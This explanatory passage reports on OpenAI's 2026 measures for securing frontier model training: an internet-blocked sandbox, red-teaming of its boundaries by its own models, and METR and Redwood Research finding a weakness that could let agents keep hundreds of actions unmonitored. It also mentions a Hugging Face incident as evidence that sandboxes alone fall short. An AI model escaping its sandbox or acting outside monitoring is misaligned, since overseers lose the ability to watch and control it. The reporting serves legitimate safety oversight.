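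OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with internet access blocked. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found previously unknown flaws, including one in widely used compression software, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its defences. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

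By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains access to the outside world. The paper also says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxes alone are not enough.

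A model trained without live internet access is like a robot that learns in a sealed hall before it works among people. It can't damage the live internet while it learns, but it also can't practise being careful there. Its developers have to imitate the outside world well enough inside the sandbox, or rely on the care it learns there carrying over to the live internet.
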